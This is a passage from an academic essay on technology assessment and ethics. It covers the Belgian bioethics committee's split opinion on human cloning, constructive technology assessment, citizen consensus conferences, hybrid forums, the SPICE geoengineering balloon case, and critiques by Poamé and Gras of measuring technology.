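The Belgian committee was slower and much less united. It adopted *Opinion no. 10*, on reproductive human cloning (Belgian Advisory Committee on Bioethics, 1999), in June 1999. According to Hottois, the opinion ran to thirty pages and began with the science, the existing laws and the arguments on both sides. The members agreed that nobody should be allowed to clone a human being in the present state of science and technique, and that if a clone were ever born, everyone should treat that person as fully human. They disagreed about how long a ban should last, who should impose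 it and why.

Some members wanted a permanent ban with criminal penalties. They believed that sexual reproduction, and the love between a man and a woman that ought to go with it, belonged to the unchanging structure of human life. They added that a clone would grow up knowing that someone else had chosen its genes for a purpose, and that it could never undo that choice.

The supporters of a moratorium preferred a ban that doctors and researchers would impose on themselves and review after a few years. They argued that genes do not determine a life, and that a clone would differ from the original more than identical twins differ from each other. They saw no scientific basis for predicting that clones would be unhappy. People had made similar predictions about children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and later studies had been reassuring. They also took seriously the wishes of infertile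 couples and people with genetic diseases.

Between these two camps, other members proposed a firm legal ban that people in the distant future might lift. They avoided claims about human nature and based their argument on society at the time. They argued that a clone would have little chance of a good life because most people were very far from accepting cloning, and they saw no good reason to change public attitudes for the sake of a new technique.

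The supporters of a moratorium used the second point of agreement against the permanent ban. They argued that if a clone is fully human, cloning cannot violate the essential dignity of human beings. This does not follow, because slavery violates the dignity of enslaved people even though they are fully human.

Hottois does not say which position he held, but he probably did not support the permanent ban. He calls the reasoning behind it conservative or even reactionary, and says its view of law would suit a theocracy. Yet the ban's supporters complained that technical processes were replacing human relations and the symbols around them, which is close to what he had feared in 1984. In 2005 he replied that technoscience only appears to lie outside symbols, and that it has positive images of its own. His 1984 criterion would not have justified a permanent ban either, since cloned people could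 respond to moral questions as well as anyone else.

### Committees and existing practice

One objection to such committees is that they make acceptable what researchers and firms are already doing. The experts discuss the conditions, the public feels reassured, and the work continues. European Voice (1997), a weekly paper on European politics, reported a complaint of this kind about the advisers' opinion on cloning from Hiltrud Breyer, a German Green member of the European Parliament. She said that allowing animal cloning was the first step towards tolerating human cloning. The president of an alliance of genetic support groups welcomed the same opinion as reassuring. Two months earlier, the paper had written that many people found the advisory group's membership too narrow and its work too secretive.

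Hottois knew the risk, and wrote that the European group had to consider what was politically possible, including pressure from industry, and that a committee must resist becoming a tool of the government that created it. He pointed to the independence of the Belgian committee, which never met its official six-month deadline and usually took one to two years, so the minister who had asked a question had often left office before the answer came. A government also cannot easily claim moral approval from a document that contains three incompatible answers.

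The committee's first opinion, on euthanasia, gives this reply some support. In 1997 the members set out four positions, from legalisation to no change in the law. The largest number favoured a procedure that required the doctor to discuss the decision with the care team, the family and an outside person, and Hottois says this position inspired the later Belgian law. A critic could object that euthanasia was already taking place illegally and that the committee helped to make it acceptable. But the members also proposed controls on a practice that had been largely hidden.

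The cloning opinions are weaker evidence for Hottois, because human cloning was not an established practice and banning it meant giving up little. IVF was a harder test, since clinics already offered it. The Belgian committee reached near-unanimity on fertility clinics by limiting its opinion to matters such as medical competence and respect for patients. It let the clinics decide whether to treat single women and same-sex couples, and did not ask whether IVF itself was morally legitimate. One member protested this omission in an anonymous note, which the committee attached to its opinion without taking up the question.

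## Later ways of assessing and governing new technologies

According to Petit's report, the Brussels conference left two difficulties, control and collective choice, for anyone assessing a technology after 1988. Hottois's other books added a third, the changing human standard. Officials, engineers and sociologists have since developed methods relevant to all three, usually without putting them in philosophical terms.

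### Taking part in design

Dutch officials and researchers began to develop constructive technology assessment in the mid-1980s. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip describe a shift of attention from a technology's effects to how people design, develop and introduce it. They also describe early discussions that include people new to the process. Governments, manufacturers and consumers all took up the idea. According to the encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, a practice counts as constructive only when it focuses on influencing design and technical change, so a hearing where residents comment on a finished factory would not qualify.

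Schot and Rip distinguish three strategies. In technology forcing, a government sets a requirement that no existing product meets and leaves firms to work out how to meet it. The US Congress did this in 1970, when it ordered car makers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent within a few years. Car makers responded with catalytic converters, and because lead ruins a converter, refiners had to start selling unleaded petrol. Strategic niche management protects a new technology from the market for a while. A city might lend electric cars to a few hundred households, so that engineers learn what to change before anyone builds a large factory. The third strategy is to create places where developers regularly meet the people their work affects.

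Schot and Rip call the general aim "modulation", meaning that developers keep pushing a technology forward while other people alter its course. This modest idea of control avoids Hottois's objection that nobody could steer technique towards an end chosen in advance, because a modulator needs only to see where a technology is heading and shift its course slightly.

However, modulation works on one technology at a time. The exhaust rules made American cars cleaner but gave no one a way to decide how far cities should depend on cars. An assessor who helps a firm address its customers' worries also makes the product easier to sell, so a follower of Ellul could regard constructive assessment as one more technique that helps the technical system grow. That suspicion is reasonable whenever participants are allowed to propose improving the product but not dropping it.

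### Citizen panels and technical democracy

The organisers of citizen panels look for people with no stake in the product, unlike constructive assessors, who mostly invite people with one. The Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. At these conferences, a small group of lay people reads background material, chooses its own questions, hears experts in public and writes a report. The Danish parliament afterwards kept the genetic engineering of animals out of its first biotechnology research programme. It is hard to say how much the panel contributed, because politicians had other reasons for caution.

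The French parliamentary office tried the method in 1998 with genetically modified crops. Fourteen citizens spent two weekends learning about the subject and then questioned experts at the National Assembly. The citizens asked for clear labels and a ban on marker genes that confer antibiotic resistance, but they did not reject the crops altogether. In 2001 the European Union decided to phase out such genes where they might harm health or the environment. The panel was again one of several groups that had wanted this, along with many scientists.

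In the same year the sociologists Michel Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe published *Agir dans un monde incertain* ("Acting in an uncertain world"), which became the main text of the French debate and gave it its usual name, *démocratie technique*. Valluy (2017), in *Des recherches en SHS sur la démocratie technique… à la formation d'ingénieurs-médiateurs*, explains their central idea, the "hybrid forum", which brings together experts and lay people. These forums start without a plan, when people mobilise over a road, a disease or a waste site. Officials try to contain the dispute in a committee or an inquiry, but it spreads beyond them again. Callon and his co-authors thought these disputes useful because, when nobody knows a technology's effects for certain, a wider range of participants makes it less likely that everyone will overlook the same danger. They wanted hybrid forums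 to supplement parliaments and courts, which would keep their powers.

Valluy, who had studied disputes over toxic waste sites in France and Germany, finds that later writers have neglected this connection. He reviews a collection from the French universities of technology whose contributors discuss workers' rights in firms, local consultations and workshops with 3D printers, but hardly mention how any of these relate to representative democracy. Valluy suspects that people retreat to local forums because a democratic agreement for the whole of humanity seems out of reach.

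Residents who meet in a hybrid forum can keep a toxic dump out of their valley, but the waste then goes to another valley, whose residents did not take part. Only a body with authority over both valleys can decide how much toxic waste industry may produce. Hybrid forums help show that groups of people can resist a technical project, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim that technology is autonomous. But they do not give a society the means to choose its goals.

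### Responsible innovation and the SPICE balloon

A British approach applies similar ideas to publicly funded research. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, divide the work into four parts:

- *Anticipation*: researchers ask early on what their work could lead to, including results they do not intend.
- *Reflexivity*, or reflection: they examine their own assumptions and purposes, and consider that other people may see the problem differently.
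- *Inclusion*: they bring in the public and interested groups.
- *Responsiveness*: they change their plans in the light of what they learn.

The framework grew partly out of a project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Scientists in the SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. They worked mostly in laboratories and with computer models, but they also planned an outdoor test in which engineers would pump water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. The water could not affect the climate. The engineers wanted data to help them design a hose about twenty kilometres long.

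Before the test could go ahead, the team had to pass a "decision gate". As Fondazione Bassetti (2013) explains in its summary of the case, an independent panel judged the team's answers to a set of criteria. The panel then advised the research councils that paid for the project whether the test should proceed, and on what conditions. It included natural scientists, engineers, social scientists and a member of a civil society group. The team had to show that it had:

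1. identified the risks and made them acceptable;
2. complied with the relevant regulations;
3. explained the nature and purpose of the test clearly;
4. described possible applications and effects, with a way of reviewing them;
5. found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought.

In June 2011 the panel accepted the team's answers on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria. The research councils postponed the test that September, and more than fifty organisations called on the government to cancel it. Social scientists also discussed the project with small groups of the public. Most participants would have allowed the balloon to fly, but very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere.

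The team itself called off the test in May 2012. Its leader, Matthew Watson, cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that two people connected with the project had filed before it began. The laboratory and computer work continued.

The panel deserves some credit for this outcome because it caused the delay during which the patent became a problem. Nobody can tell whether the panel would have stopped the test without the patent problem. The three people who wrote the framework worked alongside the project, so they are not outside judges of its success.

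The balloon was harmless, so an assessor who looked only at the effects of the test would have found almost nothing to report. The panel's doubts concerned the test's purpose and what might follow from it. In *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues make it a general requirement to reflect on the purposes of science as well as its products. The method thus covers one of Hottois's worries, a series of steps in which each makes the next possible.

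But Hottois's prudence required giving up some possibilities, and SPICE only postponed one. Anyone who believes in the technical imperative would have expected the research to continue, and in May 2025 another British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments.

### Ends, means and measurements

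Lazare Poamé, a philosopher in Côte d'Ivoire whose earlier article described the German debate, argues that technology assessment leaves out the most important question, which is what the ends ought to be. In *Les tâches d'une philosophie pratique à l'âge de la technoscience* (Poamé, 1998), he assigns that question to practical philosophy and says that assessors ask what the means ought to be. He starts from Aristotle's contrast between making a thing, which has its purpose outside itself, and acting well, which is its own purpose. Kant drew a similar line between rules of skill and moral rules. Poamé fears that assessors treat moral questions as matters of skill, and so turn ethics into a technique for reaching decisions.

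He borrows an example from Hottois's 1990 book on bioethics. An ox weighing 500 kilograms makes about half a kilogram of protein a day, while the same weight of reprogrammed bacteria would make between 5 and 50 tonnes. Hottois quoted such figures to show how narrowly people justified biotechnology. The comparison is decisive only for someone who already believes that the purpose of farming is to produce as much protein as possible.

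Poamé prefers the German practice of *Technikbewertung*, the evaluation of technique, to estimating consequences alone. Under a 1991 guideline from the association of German engineers, evaluators examine the state of a technique and its alternatives, estimate the consequences, judge them by stated goals and values, and derive options for action. Poamé wants to go further and base the goals on Habermas's discourse ethics, in which a norm is valid only if those it affects could agree to it in open argument.

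His criticism fits a cost-benefit study better than the SPICE panel, which did ask about purposes. He also does not explain how an office would organise the discussion he wants. Discourse ethics does not remove the difficulty about the human standard either, because people whom a series of drugs had made indifferent to grief might all agree to the next drug.

In *L'évaluation du fait technique, une métaphysique pour l'hypersauvage contemporain*, the sociologist Alain Gras (2010) notes that "to evaluate" can mean either to measure something or to give it value, and argues that the choice of what to measure is always subjective. A famous French diagram shows the knife becoming steadily finer and more efficient from the Stone Age to the modern kitchen. Gras objects that the comparison is based on the purpose of a kitchen knife, although stone knives had other uses besides cutting. He also writes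 that a car in town averages barely 6 kilometres an hour. This is far below what a speedometer would show because Jean Robert, whom he cites, also counted the hours that drivers work to pay for their cars.

Gras's most detailed example is the ecological footprint, which expresses consumption as an area of productive land. In the figures he uses, the average person needed about 2.4 standard hectares and the Earth could supply about 1.8, so humanity needed 1.3 planets. Burning oil uses hardly any productive land, so the footprint's designers count the forest that would absorb the carbon dioxide. Absorption rates vary with the age and type of forest. Carbon's share of the total rose from 10 per cent in 1960 to 50 per cent in 2010, so by then half the result depended on this convention.

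Gras goes too far when he says that everyone is always right about long temperature records, depending on the period. The choice of period affects how a graph looks, but carbon dioxide traps heat regardless, and Gras himself accepts that emissions affect the planet. He is more convincing when he complains that experts calculate the minimum space for hens and pigs instead of asking whether it is right to raise them that way.

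He concedes that engineers can fairly compare the fuel efficiency of petrol engines over the past century, because the engine has kept much the same purpose. A measurement can therefore work as long as its users check that the purpose has not changed.

### Assessment offices today

The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money. Other parliaments kept theirs, and *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*, a Dutch teaching text, names offices in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France. The thirty-six deputies and senators of the French office hold hearings and sign the reports themselves, while the German parliament contracts the work out to a research institute in Karlsruhe. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has taken over much of the work. Its analysts also set out policy options, which usually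 include leaving things as they are.

In December 2024 these analysts published an assessment of brain–computer interfaces, which pick up signals from the brain and let the user control a machine. A paralysed person might use one to spell words on a screen. The analysts found, among other problems, that volunteers may lose the use of their device when a medical trial ends, and that it may be unclear who owns the data from their brains. Both are ordinary questions of funding and law, although Hottois would have put the technology on his list of interventions in the human being.

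An implant of this kind can even make evaluation easier. This operative technique restores symbolic action by letting someone who could not speak spell out words, so she can say what she thinks of the implant.

Devices that alter mood are harder to judge. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator allowed him to move but made him manic, so that he ran up large debts. Without it he was clear-headed but could not look after himself. The doctors switched the stimulator off and asked him which life he preferred. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Because the effect was reversible, they could ask him while the device was not altering his judgment. Nobody could do that with an inherited change, or one that had already spread to everyone.

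### Resemblance and influence

These methods resemble what Hottois looked for after 1984, but they did not necessarily come from him or the Brussels speakers. The Dutch had begun work on constructive assessment before the conference, and the British framework came out of discussions among research funders and social scientists.

The French-language works do not cite the 1988 volume either. Poamé cites Hottois's 1990 book, and Gras does not cite Hottois. *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?* (Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude-Vincent, 2018), a survey that introduces a collection of essays, names Hottois as a leading figure in French-language ethics of technology and cites a 1982 paper and a 2004 book on bioethics. All these authors would have had reason to cite *Évaluer la technique* if they had found it useful.

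Loeve and colleagues also explain why French philosophers had little contact with assessment offices. In their account, French ethics of technology is not a branch of applied ethics. The contributors to their collection ask what a good human life could be in a technical environment and how technology has shaped human beings, and do not try to predict the consequences of current research. In the same collection, Goffi (2018) says that French philosophers of technology have generally dismissed the methods of applied ethics, and that the best known have been those with the strongest reservations about technique. Hottois fits this description in 1984 but not in his later committee work.

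Some contact came through engineering schools. Didier (1999) recalls in *Pour un questionnement éthique des choix techniques* that hardly anyone in France worked on the ethics of engineering in the early 1990s. One exception was Bertrand Hériard Dubreuil, an engineer in Lille who had studied the subject in the United States and ran a seminar on engineers' social responsibility. In 2001 he co-edited a book on technology and ethics that included Johan Schot's chapter *Constructive Technology Assessment as Reflexive Technology Politics*.

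The title of a more recent chapter sounds closer to Hottois. In the collection *Éthique, politique, philosophie des techniques* (Ménissier, 2021), Georges Legault, Johane Patenaude and Céline Verchère write about philosophy as "accompagnement" in the age of technoscience. Missa used the same idea of accompanying technique to describe Hottois's work. But by 2021 many others, including Latour and Jean-François Lyotard, had used the word "technoscience", so the title alone does not show that the chapter draws on Hottois, still less that it draws on the papers of 1987.
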